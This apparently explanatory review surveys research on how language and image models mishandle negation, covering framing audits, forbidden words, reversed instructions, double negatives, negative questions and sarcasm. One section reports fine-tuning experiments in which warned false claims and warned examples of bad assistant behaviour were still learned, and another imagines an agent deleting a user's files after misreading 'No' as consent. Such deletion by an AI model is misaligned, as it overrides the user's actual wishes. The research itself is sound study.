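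On a scale where −1 means always answering "no" to both questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 with reasoning turned off. Huang attributed −0.70 of this to the word "no" and −0.21 to its position on the page. The model's tendency to reject or accept the action itself was +0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored −0.74, also almost entirely because of word and position.

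Claude Haiku 4.5 also has the highest NSI of the commercial models in Elkins and Chun's audit, at 0.71. Their form always listed "agree" before "disagree", so a preference for the second option would have added to any preference for the negative word. This evidence is only suggestive, because Huang tested "yes" and "no" instead of "agree" and "disagree", and didn't test the small open models in the main experiment.

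Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, found that all eight of the newer models they tested, including Claude Opus 5, also leaned towards "no" on plain moral questions, though much less on average than older models.

Third, the models may have misunderstood the form. Elkins and Chun acknowledge that they never defined what agreement meant. Given a story about a possible robbery and a field called "decision," a model might write "disagree" to express disapproval of the robbery. The scoring would then count that answer as endorsing the robbery.

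### What people found when they read the answers

For the revision, two trained annotators read the 198 answers, including the reasoning, and judged each one's position on the action. The project lead settled their disagreements. The original scoring counted 102 answers as endorsements, but 39 of them (38%) weren't. In 25 of those 39, the model opposed the action, and most of the rest were uncertain or refused to take a position.

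The errors depended heavily on the wording. All nine endorsements under "should" were genuine, compared with 31 of 57 under "should not pursue the goal if it means doing it". After adjusting for how they drew the sample, Elkins and Chun estimated that genuine support across all the models fell from 34% under "should" to 26% under "should not", the reverse of the headline result. The sample was small, but estimated genuine support under the negated wordings was roughly a third in each group of models, far below 77%.

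In 26 of the 198 answers (13%), the decision contradicted the model's own reasoning. For example, a model might disagree that the man should not rob the store and then explain why robbery is wrong. The rate was 32% for the small open models, 4.5% for the US models and 3% for the Chinese ones. A program that uses only the "decision" field would act on the wrong answer, and a person checking just the reasoning wouldn't notice.

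The model wrote its reasoning after choosing, so the contradictions between them don't show how it made the choice. It may have reached a different conclusion while writing the reasoning, or produced the sort of explanation that usually accompanies such a dilemma.

Elkins and Chun revised the paper and retitled it *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*. The original abstract said that many models "interpret negated instructions as affirmations" and proposed a certification scheme based on the NSI. The revision presents the scores as possible triggers for an internal audit, with unvalidated thresholds. It also states that the study measured how stable models' opinions are, not whether models comply with instructions. "He should not rob the store" is a statement about somebody else, not a prohibition addressed to the model, so the 77% figure doesn't show whether a model that mishandles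 the statement would also disobey a prohibition.

### Commercial models and reasoning

The commercial models did better on average but varied widely. Among the US models, the NSI ranged from 0.18 for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash to 0.71 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The Chinese models scored between 0.21 and 0.36, and the small open ones between 0.64 and 0.86. Random variation between answers doesn't seem to explain the swings. When the researchers made seven commercial models answer as predictably as their settings allowed, the average NSI rose slightly instead of falling.

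Reasoning before answering seems to help. The reasoning version of xAI's Grok 4.1 had an NSI of 0.20, compared with 0.47 for the version without reasoning. An improvement makes sense, because a model that reasons first doesn't have to choose "agree" or "disagree" immediately, though this is only one pair of models. Huang found that reasoning greatly reduced the bias towards "no" in Claude Sonnet 4.5 but left smaller biases in several other models.

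Separate evidence suggests that the order of answer and explanation matters. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) had four models judge who was at fault in real disputes posted on Reddit. The verdicts they gave before explaining matched the ones they gave after explaining only 68% of the time. Some of the mismatch was noise, since the models changed their verdicts in 4% to 13% of cases when asked again with nothing changed.

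*Syntactic Framing Fragility* (Elkins and Chun, 2026), a companion audit of 23 models with the same dilemmas and wordings, also found that reasoning helped in some cases but not all. The paper describes a prompt that tells models to think through the ethics first. Averaged across the seven domains, its scores for Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 1B are both 0.857, exactly their NSI in the first audit. The two papers may share data despite describing different prompts, so it would be unwise to treat them as independent.

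The two audits also disagree about the robbery. In the first audit, the US models' combined endorsement rate fell from 98% under "should not rob" to 0% under "should not save his daughter if it means robbing the store", so nearly every US model must have swung by about 80 points or more. But the companion audit reports a swing of 0 for GPT-5.1 in both financial dilemmas. Different prompts might explain the discrepancy, but if the audits share data, one of the figures is probably wrong.

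The comparison between open and commercial models is also limited. The four small open models have only 1 to 4 billion parameters, and the researchers ran them in a compressed form that can reduce accuracy. Their poor results could therefore come from their size, the compression or differences in training, and Elkins and Chun now say the audit doesn't show that open models in general are unsafe for this kind of judgment. Their comparison of subjects is similarly tentative. The average NSI was 0.65 in finance and 0.36 in medicine, but each subject had only two dilemmas, so one unusual story could account for much of the difference.

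## How often do models produce what they were told to leave out?

Language models often use a word they were told not to use, especially when that word is the natural thing to say. *Semantic Gravity Wells*, a study by the independent researcher Shailesh Rana, measured this in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024. The forbidden word appeared in 5% of answers when the model had little tendency to use it, and in 44% when it was the model's natural answer. All of these violations count as inversions.

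### Forbidding the natural answer

Rana wrote or collected 2,500 prompts that each had one expected word. Some were unfinished idioms, such as "Spill the ___" (beans), and others drew on facts, everyday knowledge or surreal descriptions. Rana kept a prompt only if a judge model arrived at the expected word without having seen it. Qwen then had to answer each prompt in exactly one word, with no reasoning first, both with and without an added sentence such as "Do not use the word 'beans' anywhere in your answer." Rana collected 16 answers to each prompt with this prohibition, or 40,000 in total.

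The probability that the model uses the word when nothing forbids it is called the *semantic pressure*, written *P*₀.

| Semantic pressure | Prompts | Answers containing the forbidden word |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% |
| 0.8 and above | 903 | 43.9% |

A logistic curve fits the averages well:

violation rate = 1 / (1 + *e*^(2.95 − 2.76 *P*₀))

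For a word that the model would have used 5% of the time, the exponent is about 2.81 and the predicted violation rate is 6%. For a word it would have used 95% of the time, the exponent is about 0.33 and the predicted rate is 42%. So the prohibition more than halves a strong tendency but does not reduce a weak one. The model's internal probabilities show the same pattern. When pressure was 0.8 or above, the prohibition lowered the word's probability by about 56 percentage points on average. When pressure was below 0.2, the average probability hardly changed.

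The curve is much worse at predicting individual prompts, which vary widely around it. The overall violation rate of about 23% isn't very informative either, because Rana chose the prompts to cover the whole range of pressure, and ordinary requests would have a different mix.

The one-word limit also makes the task unusually hard. "The capital of France is ___" has only one correct one-word answer, so a model that may not write "Paris" has to break the rule or get the question wrong. In a longer reply, it could write "the city on the Seine". The results also come from one small, fairly old model. A larger one, or one that checks a draft before answering, could do much better. Kruthof's results for newer models aren't a good comparison, because they concern elaborate constraints on research proposals.

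### Suppression that fails in the last layers

To see where in the model the prohibition fails, Rana estimated how probable the forbidden word would be if the model answered from each of its 28 layers. The probability was close to zero in the first 22 layers, whether or not the prompt contained a prohibition, and rose only in the last six.

Among the prompts with the highest pressure, the word's final probability without the prohibition was 93% or 94%, whether or not the model obeyed once the prohibition was added. With the prohibition, the final probability was 22% when the model obeyed and 86% when it failed. Part of this gap follows from the definition of failure, because Rana counted a prompt as a failure when the model's top answer contained the forbidden word, and a top answer usually has a high probability.

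In the last layer, the artificial neurons raised the forbidden word's score more in failures (12.4 points) than in successes (9.7 points). The attention heads lowered it only slightly, and by less in failures (0.8 points) than in successes (1.2 points).

Rana also used activation patching, copying the model's state at the last token from the run without the prohibition into the run with it. When the model had successfully avoided the forbidden word, patching the final layer raised that word's probability by 38 percentage points, which undid much of the suppression. Patching the first 18 layers had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the late layers carry the effect of the prohibition, though it doesn't identify which neurons or attention heads matter most.

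Many of the errors are consistent with failed suppression. In 40% of the failures, the prohibition lowered the word's probability by more than 10 percentage points, but not by enough. In another 33%, it made little difference. The model may have barely processed the prohibition in those cases, so they are harder to tell apart from misreading.

### Does naming a word make it more likely?

In the remaining 27% of failures, the prohibition made the forbidden word *more* likely. People have a similar problem when told not to think of an elephant. The usual explanation is that mentioning a word makes it easier to produce (*priming*), and that this effect outweighs the instruction to avoid it.

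Rana tested two possible signs of priming and checked how often each occurred when the model obeyed.

| Possible sign of priming | Failures | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| The prohibition raised the word's probability | 27% | 13% |
| The model paid more attention to the word than to "Do not" | 90% | 93% |

The second sign is slightly more common in successes, so it can't explain the failures. The first version of the paper classified failures without checking successes. Rana later corrected this and several other errors, and reran all the experiments.

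The first sign is more informative, but some of the difference is again automatic. A word that the model had little tendency to use can become its top answer only if something raises the word's probability. In the 62 failures with a pressure below 0.2, the probability rose by an average of 41 percentage points. The two prompts differ only in the prohibition, so the prohibition must have caused the rise. To show that mentioning the word was responsible, rather than some other part of the added sentence, an experimenter would also need a prompt that mentions the word without forbidding it.

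Priming therefore seems to be real but not the main cause. Failures typically come from priming when the forbidden word was unlikely to begin with, and those failures are rare.

### Prohibitions that go against trained habits

Users also forbid styles and formats. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested instructions that conflict with how developers normally train models to answer. People who write example answers for training tend to organise them neatly, comment their code and get the facts right. The researchers reversed such conventions to produce eight types of instruction and wrote 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese.

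Two of the types are prohibitions. One asks for code without comments, which are notes for human readers that the computer ignores. The other bans common formatting, for example by asking for varied advice with no bullet points, lists or paragraph breaks. The table gives the English scores for some of the models, all from 2025.

| Model | Score labelled "code without comments" | Score labelled "formatting" | Both types combined |
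|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 83.7% | 72.7% | 76% |
| o3, high reasoning | 82.9% | 68.4% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 79.7% | 57.9% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.6% | 56.6% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4, with reasoning | 80.1% | 47.5% | 57% |
| GPT-4.1, no reasoning | 82.9% | 44.8% | 56% |
| Qwen3-235B, no reasoning | 85.4% | 21.7% | 40% |

The paper may have swapped the labels on the two middle columns. It lists 99 English questions about code and 41 about formatting, but the models' overall scores add up only if the "formatting" score covers 99 questions and the "code" score covers 41. About a fifth of the questions are on computer science, which fits 99 questions about code. If the labels are swapped, these models obeyed most bans on bullet points but often put comments in code when asked for none. The last column, which weights the scores by the number of questions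 behind them, is the same either way. It implies that the models in the table failed on 24% to 60% of these prohibitions.

Reasoning helped the Qwen model greatly with one type of prohibition but not at all with the other. The two versions were also trained differently, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

A third type asks for a wrong answer, like the "Generate the incorrect answer" prompts that Jang and colleagues used in 2022. Claude Opus 4 scored 90% on this type in English. The open model GPT-OSS-120B scored 33% in English and 14% in Chinese. A model that gives the right answer does the opposite of what the user asked. But the scores don't separate these answers from other failures, such as refusals, so the rate of inversion could be lower than the failure rate.

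The judge models that marked the answers agreed with human experts about 98% of the time, so marking errors can't explain most of the failures. *Inverse IFEval* attributes the failures to strong habits that models learn in training. This is similar to Rana's account, because a habit of using bullet points would make them likely before the user forbids them. The paper doesn't measure that starting tendency, though, so the connection is plausible but untested. Its questions are also deliberately odd, and the researchers compare them to IQ test puzzles and don't claim that each one is a useful request.

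### Negation in training data

Rana's prompts and the *Inverse IFEval* questions both test how a model responds to a negation in its prompt. Models can also mishandle negations in the text they are trained on, a problem that researchers described in May 2026 and called *Negation Neglect*.

The researchers made up six false claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. For each claim, they generated documents that described it as true, then added several sentences before and after the text to warn that the story was false. They *fine-tuned* models on these documents, which means they trained already trained models further. They then asked the models 50 questions about each claim and counted how often the answers treated it as true.

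| What Qwen3.5-397B received | Answers that treated the claim as true |
|---|---|
| No documents | 2.5% |
| Training on the documents without warnings | 92.4% |
| Training on the documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| The documents with warnings in its prompt, with no extra training | 15.3% |

The warnings made almost no difference to what the model learned, even though the same model mostly heeded them when it read the documents in a prompt. Putting a warning before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim didn't stop the model from learning it. Adding the true version of events, such as the name of the real winner, reduced the rate to about 40%. The researchers found the effect in all the models they tested, including GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5. Labelling a claim as fiction, or as having a 3% chance of being true, also didn't stop models from learning it as fact.

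The position of the negation mattered a great deal. When the "not" was in the same sentence as the claim, as in Sheeran "did not win", models mostly learned the correct fact. In tests of two claims, they gave the false version 0% and 7% of the time. The 7% was for an invented man who the documents said wasn't a dentist. The model denied that he was one in open-ended answers but sometimes wrote "dentist" when filling in a blank, which looks like priming through training.

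The researchers argue that training favours solutions in which the claim is true. In one experiment, they mixed in example answers to 150 questions about the claim, with each answer either denying the claim or not mentioning it. The model learned to predict the documents just as well while still denying the claim in conversation. When they removed the examples and continued training, the model soon began to assert the claim.

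It isn't clear how far the effect extends to a model's original training. If it were equally strong there, models would often treat novels as history, and they generally don't. One possible reason is that the original training data includes many texts that discuss Harry Potter as a fictional character, while the fine-tuning documents concentrated on one claim and surrounded it with an unusual kind of warning.

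The same problem can affect behaviour. The researchers trained Qwen3-30B on conversations in which an assistant behaved badly, each with a warning not to respond like this. The model learned the bad behaviour at a similar rate to when it was trained without the warnings, although this didn't happen in every model. A developer might therefore teach a model what the training text says to avoid. The 88.6% doesn't measure how often a model disobeys a "do not" in a user's request, and the 15.3% is closer to that situation.

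### Why "no elephant" can produce an elephant

A user who asks an image generator for "a room with no elephant" may get an elephant, even though a picture of a room would almost never contain one if the prompt hadn't mentioned it.

An image generator uses a *text encoder* to turn the prompt into numbers that guide the picture. Some generators use the encoder from CLIP, a model that learned to match images with their captions. Captions mostly describe what a picture shows. *NeIn* (Bui, Hoang and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 0.58% of the 414 million captions in one widely used collection contain any of 32 negative words and phrases, such as "no" and "without". Some of those captions don't describe anything missing from the picture, as in "things you cannot miss". In such a collection, the word "elephant" almost always accompanies a picture of an elephant, so a model trained on it gets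 few examples from which to learn what "no elephant" looks like.

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) found that CLIP gives "a dog" and "no dog" nearly the same numbers. In one test from the paper's benchmark, NegBench, models choose the correct description of an image from four options. Most CLIP-type models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the best scored 39%.

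On one set of photos, CLIP chose the correct description 82% of the time when it was about what the image contained, but only 3% of the time when it was about what was missing. That is far below the 25% expected from guessing, which points to a systematic error. When shown a dog, the model tends to prefer "This image does not include a dog" to "This image does not include a cat", because the first mentions something in the picture. Versions of CLIP with up to seven times as many parameters did no better. Further training on captions with negations raised one score from 39% to 54%, so a shortage of such captions in the original training data seems to be part of the cause.

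Models that answer questions about images have a similar weakness. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) tested 20 of them in *NegVQA* and found they did much worse on negated questions. As model size increased, performance first fell and then recovered, as it had in the text-only tests of earlier models.

### Asking an editor to remove something

Bui and colleagues studied programs that edit pictures according to written instructions. They used AI to add an object, such as a couch, to a photo, then gave an editor a sentence like "The image doesn't have any couch." The editor was supposed to remove the couch and leave everything else alone.

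The five image editors in the test removed the object only 3% to 32% of the time, according to a model that checked the results. HQ-Edit had the highest rate, at 32%, but it kept only 55% of the other main objects, so it was often just ruining the picture. InstructDiffusion removed nearly as many objects and kept 98% of the rest. Editors sometimes added more of what the user didn't want, such as extra trees in front of a cathedral when told "no tree in the image".

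These rates probably overstate how badly the editors handled negation. "The image doesn't have any couch" is a false statement about the photo, and an editor has to work out that it's a request to make the statement true. Most people would write "Remove the couch." After fine-tuning on similar examples, two of the editors removed the object more than 90% of the time, which shows they could learn this form of request. All five editors are several years old.

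### Current image generators

Newer generators still have the problem. In *NegT2IBench*, Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026) compared prompts such as "a red cup" and "a non-red cup". An image passed only if it contained the cup. They tested eleven generators or generator versions on 4,800 prompts, with four images for each prompt. The table shows results for five of the generators on prompts that made a single statement.

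| Generator | Correct when the statement was positive | Correct when it was negated |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 76.3% | 42.6% |
| FLUX.2-klein-9B | 72.8% | 29.0% |
| Qwen-Image | 67.5% | 35.2% |
| BLIP3-o NEXT | 67.2% | 48.7% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 55.2% | 54.8% |

Nine of the eleven models did worse on the negated prompts, by an average of 23 percentage points. The two exceptions were versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an old image generator that did badly on both kinds of prompt.

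Colour had the largest drop, from 85% to 31%. If a generator ignored "non-red" and chose at random among the benchmark's ten colours, it would avoid red about 90% of the time. A score of 31% suggests that naming a colour makes the generator more likely to use it, as in the elephant example. But real objects don't come in random colours, and some images failed for other reasons. A prompt for "a cup", with no colour, would show how often red appears anyway, but Elfatairy and colleagues left that test for future work.

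They also report that in 41.5% of all failed statements, the image showed exactly what the prompt had forbidden. This is a share of the failures, which also include missing objects and requested features that didn't appear, not the rate at which generators draw forbidden things.

A poor text encoder doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. When the researchers gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 an encoder designed to handle negation better, its overall accuracy rose only from 14.5% to 14.9%. Another setting differed between the two runs, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that the part of the generator that draws the picture must also be trained to use the encoder's information about negation.

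*T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (Gautam, Bharati and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of wording, including "no streetlights", "an unlit lamp" and "the tiger is absent". It compared pairs of images, one from a prompt that asked for something and one from a prompt that ruled it out. The paper counts a pair as inverted only if the thing is missing from the first image and present in the second. Automated scoring found 5 such pairs among about 456,000 from three open generators. The usual failure was that the thing appeared in both images, which this report also counts as an inversion because the second prompt ruled it out.

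The automated scores left most of the pairs without a clear label, so the human check is a better guide to how often this happened. Nine people examined images for 300 pairs of prompts from each of two generators, FLUX.2-klein-9B and Qwen-Image-2512. They judged that 87% of the images made from negated prompts still showed what the prompt had ruled out. It was clearly present when requested and clearly absent when forbidden in only 6% of the pairs. However, the annotators didn't agree closely with one another, and the rate could differ for real requests because a language model wrote all the prompts.

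FLUX.2-klein-9B did badly in both studies, failing 71% of the single negated prompts in *NegT2IBench*. The figure in the human check may be higher partly because the prompts differ in what counts as success. A "non-red" cup can be any other colour, whereas a village with "no streetlights" can't contain any.

Two of the three commercial generators did somewhat better than the open ones. On identical prompts, OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 responded about 3.5 times as strongly to the negation as the open generators did on average, though it scored only 0.09 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image did about as well, while Midjourney v7 was no better than the open generators. The human check didn't cover any of the three. Since the automated scoring missed many of the successes that people saw in the open generators' images, the commercial generators' scores are probably too low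 as well.

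## Do double negatives and negative questions reverse the meaning?

In logic, each "not" reverses a statement, so a model that misses one reads the sentence as its opposite. If it misses two, the mistakes cancel and it reaches the right meaning by accident.

Suppose a sentence contains *n* negations, and a model misses each one with probability *q*, independently of the others. It gets the polarity right whenever it misses an even number of them, including none. The probability of this is

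(1 + (1 − 2*q*)ⁿ) / 2.

If *q*, the chance of missing a negation, is 0.1, the model gets a single negation right 90% of the time. With two, it catches both 81% of the time and misses both 1% of the time. Two misses cancel out, so it gets the meaning right 82% of the time. With three, it is right 75.6% of the time, and for long chains its accuracy approaches 50%.

This is only an illustration. A 10% miss rate would be too low for the open models that Zhou and colleagues tested, which favoured the wrong word in more than a third of sentences with a single negation. The misses are also unlikely to be independent, because a model that ignores one "not" may well ignore the next. In the extreme case, a model that ignores every negation gets every chain with an odd number of negations wrong and every chain with an even number right.

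### Tests with two negations

An early benchmark, *ScoNe* (She, Bowman and colleagues, 2023), found something close to that extreme case. It contains 1,202 sets of six examples, and in each example the task is to judge whether one statement follows from another. If a cowboy fell off a horse, it doesn't follow that he fell off a racehorse, but if he did *not* fall off a horse, it does follow that he did not fall off a racehorse. A single negation reverses the answer, and a second one, as in "There is no way that the cowboy did not fall off a horse", reverses it back. In other examples the negation doesn't affect the answer, as when the cowboy is described as "not very old".

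The table shows how OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a model from 2022, did with two of the prompts. Both included worked examples.

| Negations that affect the answer | Without reasoning | With reasoning | A model that ignores every negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 99% | 100% |
| One | 36% | 69% | 0% |
| Two | 83% | 89% | 100% |

The model scored 69% on examples with one negation and 89% on examples with two. If it had missed each negation independently, it would have scored only about 57% on two, so it probably tended to miss both together. With reasoning, it averaged 82% over all six types of example, only about 16 points more than it would have scored by ignoring every negation.

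Microsoft's DeBERTa, another older model, could make the opposite mistake. After training on examples in which one negation reversed the answer, it scored 100% on new examples of that kind but only 9% on examples with two negations. It had apparently learned to reverse the answer once, regardless of the number of negations. Training on ScoNe's own examples raised every score to 100%.

The kind of task also mattered. She and colleagues gave text-davinci-003 unfinished stories, including one about a boy who is "not a fan of learning math" and finds out he has to take calculus. When the negation affected how the story should continue, the model wrote a sensible continuation 90% of the time without worked examples and 100% of the time with them. But these stories didn't test double negatives, and all the models in the study date from 2022 or earlier.

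*Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2026) tests negations in two separate sentences. It gave small open models an assumption and a claim, either or both of which could be negated. The models had to answer "true", "false" or "cannot be determined" with a single letter and no reasoning. For example, if the assumption is "John did not visit PlaceA", the claim "John visited PlaceA" is false. In pairs like this, the claim is true if both sentences are affirmative or both are negated, and false if only one is negated.

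Qwen3-8B was almost always right on all four combinations. Phi-4 Mini did somewhat worse when there were negations, scoring 90.5% when only the assumption had one. Doan and colleagues found a part of each model's internal state that tracks whether the two polarities agree. Replacing it with the same part from a run with the opposite relation reversed the answer more than 99% of the time. This is good evidence that the models compare the two polarities rather than ignore the negations.

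However, the case with two negations is easier than it sounds, because the assumption and the claim are identical word for word. The models also did much worse on more natural sentences. Across 155 sets, each with all four combinations, Qwen3-8B got 55% of the sets entirely right and Phi-4 Mini got 18%.

Longer chains of negations don't follow the formula either. In the logic puzzles from Bao and colleagues, three open models made many mistakes but didn't get steadily worse as the chain grew. None of these studies tested how models act on a doubly negated instruction, such as "Don't leave the old logs undeleted", so they don't show how often models do the opposite of what such an instruction means.

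### When two negatives don't make a positive

A model can count every negation correctly and still get the meaning wrong. "Not bad" could logically describe something mediocre, but people generally use it to mean "good". *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025) classes this as *litotes*, an understatement made with a negative. The survey *Computational Approaches to the Detection of Lesser-Known Rhetorical Figures* (2024) reports that earlier software for judging whether a text is positive or negative wrongly marked "he is not too bad" as negative. That error is weak evidence about current models, which are far better at reading ordinary English.

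Many dialects use *negative concord*, which *VALUE* (2022) defines as "the use of two negative morphemes to communicate a single negation". "I didn't touch nothing" means that the speaker touched nothing, but a model that cancelled the negatives would interpret it as "I touched something". An agent that made the same mistake would treat "Don't delete nothing" as permission to delete something. With three negatives, as in "nobody don't say nothing", cancelling two happens to give the right meaning because one negation is left.

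*DrawL* (2024) lists 32 varieties of English and related creoles in which negative concord (using two or more negatives to express a single negation) is common. They include African American English, Appalachian English, East Anglian English and Jamaican Creole.

*Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) tests whether models can detect negative concord in a conversation. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) compares how often models and people use it, and finds that GPT-4o and Gemma used it less than human speakers did. Neither study measures how often models misread an instruction like "Don't delete nothing," and a model could do badly on either test and still understand it. Current models have probably seen enough text like this to read it correctly most of the time, but that is a guess.

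### Sentences that people misread too

"No head injury is too trivial to be ignored" literally means that people can ignore every head injury, just as "No mountain is too high to climb" means that people can climb every mountain. *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?* (2023) credits the example to a 1979 paper by Wason and Reich and notes that people overwhelmingly read it instead as advice to take every head injury seriously.

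*Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) tested people and models on 40 sentences of this kind, including "No wound is too shallow to be left untreated." Each sentence was followed by a question such as "Can you ignore head injuries?", and only the literal answer counted as correct.

| | Literal answers |
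|---|---|
| People | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% |
| o3, low reasoning | 64% |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 83% |

More reasoning raised o3's score to 72% and left GPT-5's almost unchanged. The human participants had a harder task because they saw the sentence one word at a time and had five seconds to answer.

A high score here could be bad for users. Someone who tells an agent that "no bug is too minor to be ignored" almost certainly wants it to fix every bug, so an agent that followed the literal meaning would do the opposite of what they meant. But GPT-5's 83% doesn't measure how often it would make this mistake, because the questions were about the sentence's literal meaning, and a model can answer them correctly while still recognising what the writer intended.

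A high score doesn't always mean the model reasoned carefully, either. The tiny Llama 3.2 1B scored 80%, close to GPT-5. The correct answer in the head injury example is "yes", so a model that favours "yes" might do well on the whole set.

### What "yes" and "no" mean after a negative question

If someone answers "No" to "Don't you want to keep the files?", an English speaker will usually conclude that the person doesn't want to keep them. *Non-Sentential Utterances in Dialogue* (2015) gives a formal rule in which "no" negates the content of a positive question but leaves the content of a negative question negative. A program that treated "no" as a second negation would interpret the answer as "I want to keep the files."

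In Japanese, unlike in English, answering "yes" (はい, *hai*) to a neutral negative question confirms the negative. If the question is "Do you not want to keep the files?", "yes" means "that's right, I don't", and "no" means "that's wrong, I do". Korean speakers use both the Japanese and English systems, depending on the wording and context. German and French avoid some of the confusion by having a separate word for contradicting a negative (*doch* in German and *si* in French).

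Huang and colleagues found that answers in English aren't consistent either. They asked eight recent models negative questions about moral stories in six languages. The models had to begin with "yes" or "no" and then give their opinion in a sentence. Another model read the whole answer to determine what the first word meant. The table shows how often the first word followed the usual English rule, in which "yes" to "Do you not agree?" means "I agree" and "no" means "I don't".

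| Form of question | English | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Don't you think that was wrong?" | 99% | 80% | 77% |
| "Wasn't that wrong?" | 97% | – | 41% |
| "Do you not agree with that?" | 22% | 42% | 42% |

The change of wording mattered more than the change of language. In English, the models mostly answered "Do you not…?" in the way that textbooks describe as Japanese, even though it looks like the same question as "Don't you…?" They did this with reasoning off, low, or at the default setting. Huang and colleagues didn't ask people the same questions, so it isn't clear whether this pattern comes from English speakers or is specific to the models.

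The ambiguity can also make models look worse than they are. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* compared "Is it incorrect that…?" with "Is it not correct that…?" and scored them as if they meant the same thing.

| Model | "Is it incorrect…?" and similar | "Is it not correct…?" and similar | Second column with the scoring reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 17.5% | 82.5% |
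| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1% | 20.8% | 79.2% |

Despite scores of around 20%, both models probably understood the questions with "not" about as well as those with "incorrect". They were probably answering in the conversational way, since a question with "not" can invite agreement, and "yes" then means that it *is* correct. The last column shows the scores recalculated with this reading counted as right, assuming that every answer was a plain yes or no. Both models then do slightly better than they did with "incorrect".

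### How an agent can mistake a refusal for consent

An agent that asks before deleting something can create the same ambiguity. Suppose it asks "Should I not delete the old logs?" and the user replies "No". The user most likely means "No, don't delete them." An agent that reasons by strict logic could take the reply as "It is false that you should not delete them", cancel the two negatives and delete the logs.

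The user's first language can cause the same mistake with a different question. If an agent asks "Do you not want to keep the files?", a Japanese speaker writing in English may reply "No" to mean "No, I do want to keep them." An agent that follows the English rule will delete the files, and anyone who reads the conversation later will see what seems to be consent.

"Would you mind if I deleted the old logs?" can be misread in another way, because "No" gives permission and "Yes" is, strictly, an objection, although many people say "Yes, go ahead". A program that takes "yes" as consent and "no" as refusal would delete the logs after "Yes, I would", despite the user's objection. After "No, not at all", it would only fail to delete them.

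No one seems to have published a measurement of how often agents make any of these mistakes. The closest research is about *indirect* answers to yes-no questions, those without a "yes" or "no". *Interpreting Answers to Yes-No Questions in Dialogues from Multiple Domains* (2024) tests whether models understand them. A related paper, *Interpreting Indirect Answers to Yes-No Questions in Multiple Languages* (2023), identifies direct answers from lists of keywords, such as 네 for "yes" in Korean, but a keyword alone can't show whether a Korean speaker is confirming or rejecting a negative question.

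The results from Huang and colleagues give some idea of the risk of relying on the first word. When they interpreted "yes" and "no" by a fixed rule, that reading contradicted the rest of the model's sentence in about 3% of replies to plain questions and 31% of replies to negative ones. These replies came from models rather than users, and the rest of the sentence made the meaning clear, whereas a user who types only "No" gives the agent nothing else to check.

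## Do models take sarcasm at face value?

Small models often do, but the best model in a test published in November 2026 rarely did. Google's Gemini-3.5-Flash correctly interpreted 97% of the sarcastic remarks in short English stories, while the four smallest models correctly interpreted only about half. In nearly all the mistakes on those stories, the model took the remark literally, and so took it to mean the opposite of what the speaker intended.

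### How a listener recognises sarcasm

Two children are fighting in the back seat of a car, and their father says, "Oh, it is so pleasant here." As with Grice's "fine friend", a listener can tell that he means the opposite, because his words clash with the situation and with his plausible wish for quiet.

The Rational Speech Act framework, a theory of communication, treats this kind of understanding as reasoning with probabilities. Its standard form has three steps.

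1. An imaginary literal listener keeps only the meanings that fit the words, weighted by how likely each one was beforehand.
2. A speaker with a meaning in mind chooses words that would lead this literal listener to it.
3. The real listener works backwards from the words to the meaning that the speaker probably had in mind.

The standard form can't explain sarcasm. If someone says "The weather is amazing" in a blizzard, the first step gives the meaning "terrible" a probability of zero, and it stays zero because the later steps only multiply it.

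Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues (2025), in *(RSA)²*, solve this by having the listener infer the speaker's *strategy* along with the meaning. The strategy might be literal speech, irony or exaggeration, and each one links the words to different meanings. The listener then averages over the strategies:

P(meaning | words, situation) = sum over strategies of P(strategy | words, situation) × P(meaning | words, situation, strategy)

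Suppose the listener in the blizzard thinks there is a 95% chance that the speaker is being ironic. If an ironic "amazing" means "terrible" 90% of the time and "bad" the other 10%, the probability that the speaker means "terrible" is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 86%, and the probability that they mean "amazing" is 5%. On a sunny day, the chance of irony might be 1%, so the same sentence would almost certainly mean "amazing".

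So the listener's conclusion depends heavily on the estimated chance of irony. With estimates from people, (RSA)² matched people's interpretations of remarks about the weather slightly better than an earlier theory based on the speaker's emotions did. Without them, a model has to estimate the chance of irony itself, and its estimate can be too high or too low.

### Sarcasm in stories and on television

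The father's remark comes from multiple-choice questions used by Hu, Floyd and colleagues (2022) in *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models*. The answer options are that he doesn't want to listen to the arguments (correct), that he enjoys the fighting (literal), and two irrelevant ones, such as that he has remembered his wife's birthday. The largest models they tested, including OpenAI's text-davinci-002, did well on the questions overall but poorly on irony and humour. When they were wrong, they tended to choose the literal option.

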